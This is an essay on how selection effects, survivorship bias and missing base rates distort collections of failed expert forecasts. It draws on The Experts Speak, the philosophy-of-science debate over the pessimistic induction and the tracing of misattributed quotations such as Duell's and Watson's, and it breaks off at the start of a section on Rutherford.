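# Selection effects in collections of failed expert forecasts

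## What a collection of failed forecasts contains and leaves out

A collection of failed forecasts is a set of confident statements, usually by prominent people, chosen because they turned out wrong. Examples include an astronomer dismissing space travel, a computer manufacturer seeing no reason for anyone to own a computer, and a record company turning down the Beatles. Such collections appear in books, articles and talks, mostly as entertainment. Writers also use them to argue that because experts have been confident and wrong before, readers should discount what experts are sure of now, whether about the economy, a war or artificial intelligence. How far a collection supports that argument depends on how its entries were selected.

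One large collection is *The Experts Speak*, which the satirist Christopher Cerf and the magazine editor Victor Navasky published in 1984. The enlarged edition, Penguin Random House's *The Experts Speak* (1998), has 480 pages and, according to the publisher, "a couple of thousand" examples from economics, politics, crime, history, science and other fields. Not all of these are forecasts, so the number of failed forecasts must be smaller. Time's *Look It Up*, a review of the first edition, noted that the book opened with Martin Luther's view that the world did not exist more than 6,000 years ago, and the publisher says the enlarged edition includes "just plain lies".

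### How the compilers found their experts

The book began with a public appeal. In *Navasky's Satire*, a column from the early 1980s, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported that Navasky was starting an "Institute of Expertology" whose first mission was to write the book. Navasky wanted the public to mail examples of failed expertise to an address in New York. His own examples included the Astronomer Royal calling space travel "utter bilge" in 1956 and Franklin Roosevelt saying in 1922 that aeroplanes were highly unlikely to be able to sink a fleet in battle. Readers had no reason to send in correct forecasts, and the Institute had no use for them. The appeal was a good way to fill an anthology, but the resulting collection can't show how often experts fail.

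When the two men turned to the Iraq war some twenty years later, they asked the public again. The Nation's *The Experts on Iraq* invited the magazine's online readers to send statements by politicians, professors, pundits and soldiers who had been wrong about Iraq, and asked for "exact quotations (the shorter the better)". This request favored short statements, so a long, heavily qualified forecast could be just as wrong as a short one and still be of little use to the book.

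Cerf and Navasky never hid that they left out correct forecasts; the omission was the joke. In a 2008 essay, they recalled critics complaining that their original study "failed to find a single expert who was right". They wrote that they had readily conceded that, in statistical theory, experts might be right as much as half the time, but that evidence of the correct half had proved very hard to find. On Bill Moyers Journal (2008), Navasky explained that people who had called the Iraq war a bad idea were extremists and so did not count as experts, and Cerf added that they "pollute our sample". When Moyers asked whether they had found anyone who got it right, Cerf named Dick Cheney, who in a 1994 interview had foreseen that an American army in Baghdad would end up caught between Sunnis and Shiites, possibly as an occupying power for years. By 2003 Cheney was vice president and expected Iraqis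 to greet American troops as liberators, and Cerf and Navasky quote him from this later period among the experts who were wrong.

The book is fair as satire, but it misleads readers who take it for a survey. Martin Gottlieb enjoyed it as a joke in his 1986 newspaper review, *'Experts speak' a fun book*, but he also wrote that any reading of it would demonstrate that being bad at predicting is "hardly a distinguishing characteristic". A collection of failed forecasts cannot demonstrate that, however long it is.

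### The four cells

Forecasts about whether something new will come about fall into four groups, depending on whether experts said yes or no and whether it has come about.

| | It came about | It has not come about |
|---|---|---|
| Experts said no | Overturned dismissal: space travel is "utter bilge" | Standing dismissal: no machine will run for ever without fuel |
| Experts said yes | Fulfilled promise: H. G. Wells on nuclear energy | Failed promise: Thomas Edison on a battery that would finish off the petrol car |

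A dismissal is a confident statement that something cannot be done, does not exist or will not happen. It is overturned if events or evidence have shown it to be wrong, and standing if they have not. A standing dismissal has not necessarily been proved right, and some may later be overturned.

*The Experts Speak* takes its forecasts from the two cells in which experts erred. Dismissals seem to be more common than promises, at least in the publisher's advertising. Of the six quotations Penguin Random House uses to advertise the book, five dismiss something: a Civil War film, guitar groups, Japanese cars, home computers and Bill Clinton's chances of re-election. The sixth is a promise, the economist Irving Fisher's "permanently high plateau" for share prices in October 1929, though a reader could also classify it as a dismissal of the possibility of a crash.

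Such a book leaves out the two cells in which experts were right, so readers can't use it to calculate how often experts are wrong. Its two thousand errors would fill the same 480 pages whether they came from four thousand forecasts, which would make experts wrong half the time, or from two million, which would make them wrong once in a thousand.

Lists of one person's mistakes have the same defect. Gottlieb quotes four of Wells's failed predictions, including that submarines would do nothing but suffocate their crews and that the First World War would be the last war. But he also observes that Wells stood out for his willingness to predict. Someone who makes three hundred forecasts will usually give a compiler more errors to list than someone who makes three, but may still have a lower error rate.

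### Selection effect, survivorship bias, denominator, base rate

Statisticians have names for the errors here, and an example about restaurants can illustrate them. Suppose a hundred restaurants opened in a town ten years ago and twenty are still open. A cook thinking of opening one asks the owners of those twenty how it went, and they all say it went well.

The cook's sample has a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way cases are gathered depends on how they turned out. Owners who went bankrupt are no longer there to ask. This is survivorship bias, which comes from seeing only the cases that lasted or that people remember. The cook also lacks a denominator, the total needed to turn a count into a rate. Here that total is the hundred restaurants that opened, and for forecasts it is the number of comparable forecasts, right and wrong. With the denominator, the cook could work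 out that twenty restaurants in a hundred lasted. That is the base rate, how often something occurs in the whole group, before one knows anything about a single case.

If the local newspaper asks its readers for stories of restaurants that failed, it will receive at most eighty, none of them about a successful restaurant. Anyone who reads those stories may well conclude that nobody can run a restaurant in that town, the opposite of what the cook concluded from the same hundred restaurants. *The Experts Speak* was compiled in the same way, by collecting failures. Survivorship bias also affects such a collection, because an old forecast can reach a compiler only if somebody wrote it down and somebody later thought it worth repeating.

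### Diagoras and the pictures

The point is at least two thousand years old. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods* (in English at Project Gutenberg), a speaker named Cotta, arguing against the Stoic belief that the gods look after human beings, tells a story about Diagoras, known as the atheist. When Diagoras was visiting Samothrace, a friend showed him pictures of people who had survived dangerous storms and said they proved how many the gods had saved in answer to prayer. Diagoras replied that he could see the ones who were saved, but "where are those painted who were shipwrecked?"

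Cotta tells a second, less quoted story. Diagoras was at sea in a storm, and the frightened sailors told him they deserved it for taking an atheist aboard. He pointed to other ships struggling in the same storm and asked whether they thought Diagoras was on those too. This time he did not have to ask for the cases the sailors had left out, because the ships with no atheist aboard were in plain view.

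In *The New Organon* (1620), Francis Bacon used the story of the pictures as an example of a fault in human understanding, but he changed it slightly. According to an editors' note in the James Lind Library on the Latin text, *Novum organum scientiarum*, Cicero's Diagoras asks only about the shipwrecked, while Bacon's asks about those who died after they had called on the gods. The change matters because, among the drowned, only those who had prayed are evidence against prayer. To learn whether prayer made any difference, one would also need the sailors who never prayed, both the drowned and the saved. The full comparison again has four cells, and the temple wall displayed only the sailors who had prayed and survived.

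Bacon observed that people who believe in astrology, dreams and omens notice the predictions that come true and pass over the failures, "though this happen much oftener". A collection of failed forecasts does the reverse, since it includes only the misses. Bacon's explanation, that people who have adopted an opinion make everything else support it, covers both cases. Believers in omens notice hits because hits support their belief, and someone who already thinks that experts know nothing has the same reason to notice misses.

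### Why striking errors stay in the mind

In his next aphorism, Bacon adds that the mind is moved most by things that strike it suddenly and fill the imagination, and that it then assumes everything else is somehow like them. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed and tested a similar idea, that people often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this mental shortcut the availability heuristic. It works fairly well because common things are usually easier to recall, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

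In one of their experiments, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and on others the sexes were reversed. People asked to write down the names recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people were asked whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Letters such as K and R come third in English words more often than first, but most participants in a different experiment thought the opposite, presumably because words are easier to search for by their first letter.

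The letter result has held up. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of repeated psychology experiments, lists a successful repetition from 2016 with about 2,900 participants. The fame result looks weaker than it did in 1973, since a later test on 195 Canadian students found a much smaller effect. Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism. Some hold that the feeling of ease matters in itself, apart from how many examples a person recalls. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias could account for all 200 significant results in favour of that idea. Publication bias is also a selection effect, because journals print the experiments that worked. The safer conclusion is that people who judge from a lopsided set of examples can get the proportions wrong, whatever the mechanism.

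Failed dismissals are likely to be memorable. Research reviewed in *The effect of shared distinctiveness on source memory* found that people remember events better when they are bizarre, stir emotion or stand out from their surroundings, and better still when they are distinctive in more than one way. When a great scientist rules out something that is now taken for granted, both the scientist's name and the size of the mistake make the dismissal distinctive. As Gottlieb put it, "The more revered the predicter, the better the reading". An engineer's correct prediction that a bad design would not work has neither of these features.

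### Four filters

Memory is one reason the forecasts in a collection differ from the forecasts experts make, but much of the difference comes from how forecasts are recorded and selected. Correct dismissals mostly go unrecorded, because nobody has a reason to look back when nothing happens, and Nader complained that even widely reported predictions got little follow-up. The totals are unknown, since nobody kept a list of everything that astronomers, admirals and record companies said would never happen. Compilers choose quotations for their irony, which favours blunt sentences over careful ones and lines improved in the retelling over what the speaker really said. Compilers also decide after the event who was an expert. The Institute of Expertology accepted anyone whose title, office or command of jargon led people to presume knowledge. But in the Los Angeles Times' *A surge in punditry*,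 its founders excluded Barack Obama on the ground that he had no foreign policy experience, although his supporters could say that he had not shared the consensus on Iraq.

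## Working out what the collection is meant to prove

People who cite a collection of failed forecasts rarely say what they think it proves. They quote the astronomer who called space travel "utter bilge", then mention someone who is sure of something today. The first step is therefore to write out the whole argument, including its conclusion. Four conclusions are common, and they need very different evidence.

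- Experts can be wrong (existence). One genuine case establishes this, provided that the speaker said it, knew the subject and was mistaken.
- Experts are often wrong (frequency). This needs a denominator, which a collection of failures cannot supply.
- Experts err more in one direction than in the other (comparison). This needs two denominators. Suppose a book contains sixty overturned dismissals and twenty failed promises. If experts made 6,000 dismissals and 200 promises in those years, one dismissal in a hundred failed and one promise in ten. The promises were less reliable, although the book has three times as many failed dismissals.
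- This expert is probably wrong now (prediction). This needs an error rate for forecasts of the same kind, made with similar confidence, and then whatever anyone knows about the case itself, including the expert's reasons.

A collection of failed forecasts shows that experts can be wrong, but the people who quote it usually want to predict whether other forecasts will fail. If the compiler chose the cases because they failed, twenty of them still show only that experts can be wrong. This is easy to overlook because more examples seem to make the evidence stronger.

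### The coffeepocalypse argument

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay about an argument he kept hearing from people who dismiss the dangers of AI. In the latest version, a social media thread, someone argued that people once feared coffee would cause great trouble and it turned out to be harmless, so AI will turn out to be harmless too. Alexander called such arguments "coffeepocalypses" and said he could not see why intelligent people found them convincing. He parodied the reasoning by concluding that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly thought that halibut were not fish.

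Alexander then remembered admiring an argument with the same form. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about advanced AI, had pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But a hostile listener could reduce it to the claim that because one thing was possible, superintelligent AI is possible too. The coffee argument and the Rutherford argument support opposite sides of the debate about AI, and anyone who rejects one of them for its form has to reject the other.

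Alexander tried several interpretations of such examples. One was to treat them as existence proofs, but he thought this achieved very little, because it refutes only people who claim absolute certainty, and few do. For example, someone who doubts that their lottery ticket will win has no reason to reconsider when they hear that someone else won.

An example might also work as a reminder of similar cases. Rutherford's mistake brings to mind other failed dismissals, of aeroplanes or computers, and the coffee example brings to mind the panics about marijuana and violent video games. But most people could just as easily recall examples on the other side. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, and those who said that perpetual motion was impossible were right. Such a reminder can guide people only once someone has shown that one kind of case is more common than the other,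 which again requires evidence about frequency. Alexander suspected that nobody had ever done this and that it might be impossible in principle. He also admitted that insisting on it would rule out more than nine-tenths of all discourse.

One can also treat an example as one piece of evidence among many. Alexander compared this to forecasting a war. Someone who expects Russia to defeat Ukraine might mention that Russia has good tanks. No single fact like this can settle the question, but any case has to be built from such facts. How much the tanks should count depends on how the speaker came to mention them. Suppose that a hundred features of an army matter as much as its tanks, and that the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Russia will be ahead on some of the hundred whoever is going to win, so a speaker who looks for a Russian advantage will find one, and the listener learns almost nothing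 from hearing about it. If the speaker instead picks a feature at random and Russia is ahead on it, the listener should become slightly more confident that Russia will win.

The same goes for quotations. A compiler who looks for spectacular mistakes will find some however often experts are wrong, so one more example should hardly change a reader's estimate of how often they are. The Rutherford story would be stronger evidence if it had come from a random sample of everything physicists of the time said about the future. Even then, Alexander thought, one randomly chosen example would count for little compared with direct evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous.

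Coffee may not be a good example of a false alarm. People feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander noted that organising in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution.

### When an example is enough

Examples of failure have one proper use, which is to rebut claims of certainty, and Alexander may have underrated it. People sometimes say that something is impossible, often on the grounds that the leading experts agree and there is no need to look further. One well-documented case in which the leading experts agreed and were wrong shows that their agreement does not guarantee that they are right. Anyone who relied on it must then explain why the experts think what they think, which improves the discussion. Alexander had himself used an example this way, to show that a line of argument can fail and to push people towards a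 more sophisticated one.

Citing a failed forecast against a new claim works best when both rest on the same reasoning. If someone argues that a machine will never exist because nobody now has any idea how to build it, a good reply is to cite one that nobody had any idea how to build a few years before it existed. Citing the record company that turned down the Beatles wouldn't answer that argument, because the company's mistake rested on different reasoning.

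Examples can also count against claims that fall just short of certainty. If experts put their chance of being wrong at one in a million, a million such statements should contain about one mistake. If a collection has twenty mistakes made with that confidence, the experts were overconfident unless they made something like twenty million comparable statements, which is hard to believe. A rough upper limit on the number of statements is therefore enough. But the method doesn't work against experts who claim to be 95% sure, because one would expect twenty mistakes in four hundred such statements, and experts have surely made many more than four hundred.

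### Laudan's list

Philosophers of science have argued for more than forty years about a list of this kind. Scientific realists hold that a theory which makes many successful predictions is probably at least roughly true, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Their opponents reply that many successful theories of the past turned out false, so today's probably will too. Philosophers call this reply the pessimistic induction.

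The dispute predates its name and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, was raging in Paris in the 1890s. Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that each year's celebrated discoveries were eventually admitted to be ridiculous mistakes, and that people had no right to suppose their own century an exception. In 1895 the physiologist Charles Richet answered the critics of science by citing a prediction that had proved wrong. Two researchers had written in 1823 that, almost certainly, nobody would ever find the colouring matter of the blood, but Richet noted that scientists had isolated and analysed it forty years later. Both men cited past errors by scientists, Tolstoy as a reason to distrust science and Richet as a reason to expect more from it.

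In 1981 Larry Laudan, in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, gave the pessimists their best-known evidence. He listed twelve theories that had once been successful and well confirmed, but whose central terms, by present lights, referred to nothing real:

- the crystalline spheres that ancient and medieval astronomers thought carried the planets
- the medical theory of the humours, which traced illness to an imbalance of bodily fluids
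- the theory that static electricity was an effluvium, an outflow of fine matter
- catastrophist geology, which included a worldwide flood
- the chemists' theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release
- the caloric theory of heat, which treated heat as a fluid
- the vibratory theory of heat
- vital force theories in physiology
- the electromagnetic aether
- the optical aether, a medium that was thought to carry light
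- the theory of circular inertia
- theories of spontaneous generation

Some of these successes were impressive. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light, which relied on the optical aether, implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round disc's shadow, and experiment confirmed it.

Laudan wrote that he could extend the list "ad nauseam". He also guessed, with an "I daresay", that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we still think refer to something, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. Philosophers have quoted this six-to-one ratio ever since, but Laudan did not get it by counting. Earlier in the paper, he granted that properly testing whether successful theories refer to real things would take "extensive sifting of the historical record", which he could not do there.

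### Generalization or counterexample

In *Historical Inductions*, Moti Mizrahi accuses the pessimists of cherry-picking, which he says need not be deliberate. His main target is a newer list of twenty cases by the philosopher Peter Vickers, which includes Kekulé's theory of the benzene molecule and Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionized helium. Mizrahi complains that Vickers never says exactly how the cases are supposed to challenge realism, and he finds two possibilities.

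If the list is meant to support a generalization, the argument is that all the successful theories on it are false, so most successful theories are false. That inference would require a sample in which every successful theory had the same chance of appearing. Only false theories could get on this list, so the fact that all its entries are false is not evidence that most successful theories are false.

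As counterexamples, the entries refute only the claim that successful theories are always true. Realists claim that such theories are probably true, and a few exceptions don't refute that. Mizrahi compares this to smoking, which raises the risk of lung cancer even though some smokers never get it.

These two readings correspond to frequency and existence. A pessimist can also fall back on the claim that current theories could turn out false, but Mizrahi replies that nobody denies this and that it needs no support from the history of science.

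Ludwig Fahrbach defends realism in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, but he concedes that exceptions can threaten even the claim that successful theories are "probably" true. One or two do no harm, he writes, but the pressure grows quickly after that, and pessimists need only show that "a significant proportion" of successful theories are false, not that most are. This makes their task easier than Mizrahi allows, although they still cannot calculate a proportion without knowing the total number of successful theories.

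Vickers has described a use for such cases that needs no sampling. In a 2017 paper summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that critics of realism must, for each case, reconstruct how the old theory led to its correct prediction, identify the assumptions that deserve a realist's belief and show that at least one of them was not even roughly true. The realist then only has to show that the prediction could have followed from the theory without that assumption. Cases used in this way are tests, so it is sensible to choose hard ones.

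Readers can take one entry from a collection of failed forecasts, find the step at which the expert's reasoning failed, and ask whether an expert today relies on the same step. If so, they have a reason to doubt today's expert, even without knowing experts' error rate. Unfortunately, most collections print the expert's conclusion without the reasoning.

Hindsight can bias this kind of work. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, objected that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so it is no surprise when the two coincide. Stathis Psillos replied that one can often trace the sources of success independently. Einstein, for example, didn't need his own theory of gravity to tell how much of the shift in Mercury's orbit Newton's theory explained. Stanford's objection applies more strongly to failed forecasts,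 because anyone who knows that a machine was eventually built will easily find a flaw in the argument that it couldn't be.

Stanford also proposed a "new induction", which concerns scientists more than theories. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, so current theories probably have good alternatives that nobody has thought of yet. He lists eight such episodes. Mizrahi objects that Stanford did not choose them at random either, and he disputes some of them. In the case of heredity, Gregor Mendel presented his experiments in 1865, three years before Charles Darwin proposed his theory of pangenesis, so somebody had already thought of the alternative. The heredity objection is weak, because Mendel's work had to be rediscovered in 1900 and Stanford's argument is about what the scientific community as a whole considers.

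### Drawing theories at random

Mizrahi also tried the kind of count that Alexander suspected nobody had made. For a 2013 paper, he collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of these theories, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. The philosopher Brad Wray called the work preliminary.

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi responded with a larger search. He looked for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit" in the Oxford dictionaries of chemistry and physics and in *The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science*. He found 1,046 entries and again drew 40 at random. He classed 32 as accepted, three as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and five as debated, including superstrings and the multiverse.

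Forty is a small sample, but Mizrahi can fairly say that most of the entries his search found in these three books concern things scientists still believe in. By the usual calculation, 32 out of 40 is compatible with about 65% to 90% of all the entries being accepted. The main problem is that it is much less clear whether the entries represent everything scientists have believed in.

Drawing theories at random from reference works cannot correct for survivorship bias in the works themselves. A dictionary of chemistry defines the terms chemists use now and omits most abandoned ideas. Suppose that scientists have accepted 1,000 theories over time and abandoned 800 of them, and that today's reference works have entries for 190 of the 200 survivors but only 40 of the 800 others. Then 190 of the 230 entries, or 83%, describe accepted theories, and a random draw of 40 entries would contain about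 33 of them. That is almost exactly Mizrahi's result, even though four out of five theories in this example failed.

Mizrahi anticipated part of this objection. He notes that the *Companion* goes back to the Renaissance and that the dictionaries have entries on discarded ideas. He mentions caloric and phlogiston, though neither is among the forty he lists. But he would also need to show that an abandoned theory is about as likely to get an entry as an accepted one, and he gives no evidence of that. Laudan made a similar complaint against realists in 1981, saying that they relied on "whiggish" histories, which cover only past theories that resemble current ones.

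Some of the forty entries also depend on the same theory. Six of the 32 accepted ones are ion, ion pair, ion atmosphere, radical ion, counterions and ionization energy. If chemists ever gave up the idea of ions, they would have to abandon all six.

Mizrahi's other evidence is weaker. He searched journal articles published since the early 1980s for the word "posit" and its variants. He found 32 current posits in 50 results from the life sciences and 42 in 50 from physics, against twelve abandoned posits on Laudan's list. But a physicist writing in 1990 had no reason to posit caloric, and Laudan's list is only as long as he chose to make it. Mizrahi also argues that if the history of science were a graveyard of theories, no theoretical idea would have lasted more than two centuries, whereas oxygen and molecules have. This argument confuses the claim that most theories are abandoned with the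 claim that all are, the same mistake he finds in the counterexample reading of Vickers's list.

A better sample would come from old reference works. Someone could draw forty entries from a chemistry dictionary printed in 1850 and check which ones lasted. The dictionary would provide a sampling frame, a full list of cases fixed without regard to how they turned out, because its compilers could not know which entries would last. The result would still describe only the ideas of 1850.

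### How common true theories are

Even a perfect count of past theories might not settle whether current ones are true. Peter Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that the inference fails even if the pessimists have their history right. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, used a medical test to illustrate the problem. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among a thousand people, one sick person and about fifty healthy ones will test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 2% chance of being ill, even though the test is fairly good, because the disease is rare.

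Suppose that every true theory succeeds and only 5% of false ones do. Among 121 theories, of which one is true, the true theory and six of the 120 false ones will succeed. This gives Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories to one successful true one, even though testing for success has ruled out 95% of the false theories. The ratio may therefore show only that true theories were rare in the past, not that success is a poor sign of truth.

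Whether this is good news for current theories depends on what share of today's candidate theories are true. A successful theory would have one chance in seven of being true if today's candidates were as poor as those 121, and about a 95% chance if half of them were true. Magnus and Callender think we can't count the candidates or even sample them fairly. They compare the pessimists to someone who pours half the balls from one urn into another, draws only from the second urn, and then makes claims about the first. Even a random sample of past theories supports conclusions about current ones only if the two groups are alike, and the two sides disagree about whether they are. The same criticism applies to an optimistic conclusion drawn from Mizrahi's samples, and Magnus and Callender find the same fallacy in the realists' argument that the success of theories would be a miracle if they weren't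 true.

Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, replied that calling the pessimists' argument a fallacy loses sight of its purpose, and that realists should keep challenging its premises. On one common reading, Laudan wanted to show that success is not a reliable sign of truth, not to forecast the fate of current theories. That is a fair point about his aim, but the example of the 121 theories shows that his ratio could not have achieved it alone. He would need to examine the individual cases as Vickers recommends.

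Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, adds that rival theories about the same thing are not independent draws. If the first five suspects Hercule Poirot examines all have alibis, he should suspect the sixth more, not conclude that nobody committed the murder. In the same way, each theory that scientists rule out can make the remaining ones more probable, as long as there are fairly few plausible rivals, though nobody knows whether there usually are.

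Fahrbach and Wray also disagree about whether the present is special. In an earlier paper, Fahrbach argued that scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so the theories on Laudan's list date from the period that produced the first 5% of all scientific work to date. He thinks it would be hard to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted in the past 50 to 80 years and later gave up. Wray replied that an optimist could have used the same argument in 1890 or 1950 and would have been wrong. Fahrbach answers that those optimists would have been defending theories with much less evidence than today's. He has a point, but recent theories have also had less time to fail.

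A similar dispute arises when someone quotes an astronomer of 1956 against an astronomer of today. The modern astronomer knows more, but the one in 1956 also knew more than his predecessors, and more quotations from 1956 will not show whether the difference is large enough to prevent a similar mistake. Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about science in general with "retail" arguments about particular things. Early in the twentieth century, physicists came to accept atoms because of specific theories and experiments, such as Jean Perrin's in 1908, not because they had counted how many earlier theories about atoms had turned out true.

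### A list that supports a prediction

Sometimes a record of failures does justify doubt about the next case. Ruhmkorff gives an example from medicine. John Ioannidis examined 45 studies from leading journals, each cited more than a thousand times, and compared them with later and more powerful research. That research contradicted 16% of the studies, and another 16% had reported effects at least twice as large as the later research found. Nobody had retested 24%. Of the retested studies, 41% had failed in one of these two ways. In a comparison group of less cited articles from the same journals and years, the figure was 33%.

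Ioannidis selected studies by journal and number of citations, not by whether they had failed, so he could calculate what share failed. He counted published findings, which are easier to tell apart than theories, and research methods changed little over the period he covered, 1990 to 2003. His figures are still imperfect because some of the studies may have failed after he stopped looking. He also counted a result as exaggerated only if the later effect was less than half the original, a rule that depends on which study came first.

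Ruhmkorff concludes that people should expect a similar failure rate in other early, highly cited medical studies. Someone who reads about a famous new treatment that only one study has tested can therefore start from roughly a 40% chance that better research will contradict the result or find an effect less than half as large. The figure does not apply to well-tested ideas such as the germ theory of disease, and Ruhmkorff does not think such local findings can be combined into a case for distrusting science as a whole.

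## Checking the quotations

Before asking what an overturned dismissal proves, a reader should check that the speaker really said it. Four steps are enough for most quotations:

1. Find the earliest source. Ideally it dates from the time of the remark, and it must not be another collection.
2. Read the passage around the sentence.
3. Write down the exact claim, with its date, its conditions and the period it covers.
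4. Only then decide whether the claim was wrong.

Some famous quotations turn out to be invented, meaning nobody can show that the speaker said anything of the kind. Others are misattributed, because the words came from someone else or grew out of a remark about something else. Many are cut short and omit conditions the speaker attached, and the rest are genuine.

### The patent commissioner

Many collections quote Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, as saying that "everything that can be invented has been invented". The TRW Corporation used the line in magazine advertisements in 1985. Samuel Sass, a retired General Electric librarian, doubted it and asked the company for its source. Sass (1989) recounts in *A Patently False Patent Myth* that TRW's advertising manager referred him to two books. One, Cerf and Navasky's *The Experts Speak*, prints the line as part of Duell's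 1899 report to President McKinley. Its source note cites only the other book, a 1981 collection by Chris Morgan and David Langford, which tells the story about an unnamed "director" of the Patent Office and gives no source. Sass wrote to Navasky to ask where and when Duell had said it, but got no reply.

Sass read Duell's report, which is only a few pages long. In it, Duell recorded 25,527 patents for 1899, compared with 435 for 1837, and asked Congress to help improve the patent system. The quotation is invented. The two books and the advertisements all go back to one unsupported sentence from 1981, so they are not three independent sources.

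The legend is much older than Duell's part in it. Garson O'Toole runs Quote Investigator, a website that traces quotations. The earliest version reported in his *Anecdote Origin* (O'Toole, 2023) comes from an 1883 issue of a New York journal, *The Electrician*. In that version, an unnamed patent examiner had resigned some forty years earlier because he thought human inventiveness had reached its limit, and had taken up portrait painting. Eber Jeffery investigated the story for a government records survey and reported in 1940 that he had found no evidence that anyone had left the Patent Office for such a reason.

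Jeffery did find a sentence that may have started it. In 1843 Henry Ellsworth, then the patent commissioner, told Congress that the yearly progress of the arts "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". He was only exaggerating to show how fast the number of patents was growing, because the rest of his report listed fields in which he expected more. Collections that print only the quoted sentence leave out this context.

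Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* reprints a comic sketch from *Punch's Almanack* for 1899 that contains the words later attributed to Duell. In the sketch, a self-described genius visits a publisher and asks for a clerk who can examine patents. The office boy replies that this is quite unnecessary, because everything that can be invented has been invented. The sketch is a plausible source because its date matches that of the supposed quotation, but nobody has traced how the line came to be attributed to the commissioner.

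### Five computers

Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. His biographer Kevin Maney searched speeches, documents and press articles of the time and could not find the remark. Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, quotes IBM's explanation, which concerns a statement by Watson's son. In April 1953, Thomas Watson Jr. told stockholders that the company had taken the plans for one machine, the IBM 701, to some twenty possible customers. IBM had expected five orders and received eighteen.

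If that is the origin, the usual version names the wrong Watson, moves the remark back ten years and turns a sales estimate for one expensive model into a forecast about all computers. Fred Shapiro, who edits *The Yale Book of Quotations*, found nothing earlier in print than Morgan and Langford's 1981 book. But in 1965, still more than a decade after the event, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* had published a similar story in which Watson put American demand in the early 1950s at five machines at most.

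Other people did hold such views. Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote in 1946 that it was "very possible" that one machine would be enough for the whole country. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, *Business Week* reported in 1963 that the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten giant computers would satisfy everyone. A compiler who wanted a documented example could therefore print Darwin's, although he hedged his forecast and did not run IBM.

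The Watson line would also be hard to score if it were real, because a scorer would first have to decide what period it covered. The computer engineer Gordon Bell pointed out that a 1943 forecast of five computers would have been correct for about ten years.

### 640K

Bill Gates of Microsoft supposedly said in 1981 that 640 kilobytes of memory, the most that programs could use on early IBM personal computers, "ought to be enough for anybody". O'Toole (2010), in *Quote*, traces the attribution only as far back as January 1990. Ghory (2007), in *Did Bill Gates say the 640k line?*, reprints a 1996 interview in which Gates said he had made stupid and wrong remarks, "but not that".

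Gates's denial is weak evidence, since the quotation embarrasses him. The nine-year gap is stronger evidence that he never said it, and one of Ghory's readers remembered people telling the same story about the head of IBM. Another reader pointed to a recording of a 1989 talk in which, by that reader's account, Gates said he had believed 640K was more than anyone would need for a long time, but had since learned otherwise. The famous line is probably invented, but Gates seems to have made a milder mistake about how long 640K would be enough.

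### A computer in the home

In *The Experts Speak*, Cerf and Navasky quote Ken Olsen, founder of the large computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), as telling a 1977 convention in Boston that there is no reason for any individual to have a computer at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, reports that they got this from a 1982 interview with David Ahl, who had once worked on a plan for DEC to sell personal computers. The plan had failed because Olsen did not support it. In a history of Silicon Valley that a magazine serialised in 1984, Ahl recalled Olsen making much the same remark at a company meeting about the plan. Many people cite *Time* magazine for the quotation, but Shapiro could not find it there or in any other source from around 1977. The only evidence is therefore the account of Ahl, who had lost an argument with Olsen and who placed the remark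 in two different settings.

In 2000, Olsen called the usual reading of the quotation ridiculous, since his family had used computers at home almost from the start. He said he had objected to the idea of a computer that ran the whole household, so that anyone who took food from the refrigerator at night would have to report it or upset the meal plans. The fact-checking site Snopes accepts this and treats the quotation as a sensible remark taken out of context. Olsen probably did say something of the kind, and the collections probably cut it short, but he gave this explanation more than twenty years later and had a reputation to protect.

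A better example of Olsen's misjudgment may date from 1983. O'Toole found a *Business Week* passage, seen only as a Google Books snippet, in which Olsen predicted that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business". Olsen's reason was that users wanted to share files and have several people on one system. Companies later met both needs by connecting personal computers in networks. Because Olsen gave his reasoning, readers can see where it failed, which they can't do with the line about home computers.

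### Moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, certainly dismissed atomic power as moonshine, but the published versions of his remark differ. He was speaking in Leicester on 11 September 1933, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

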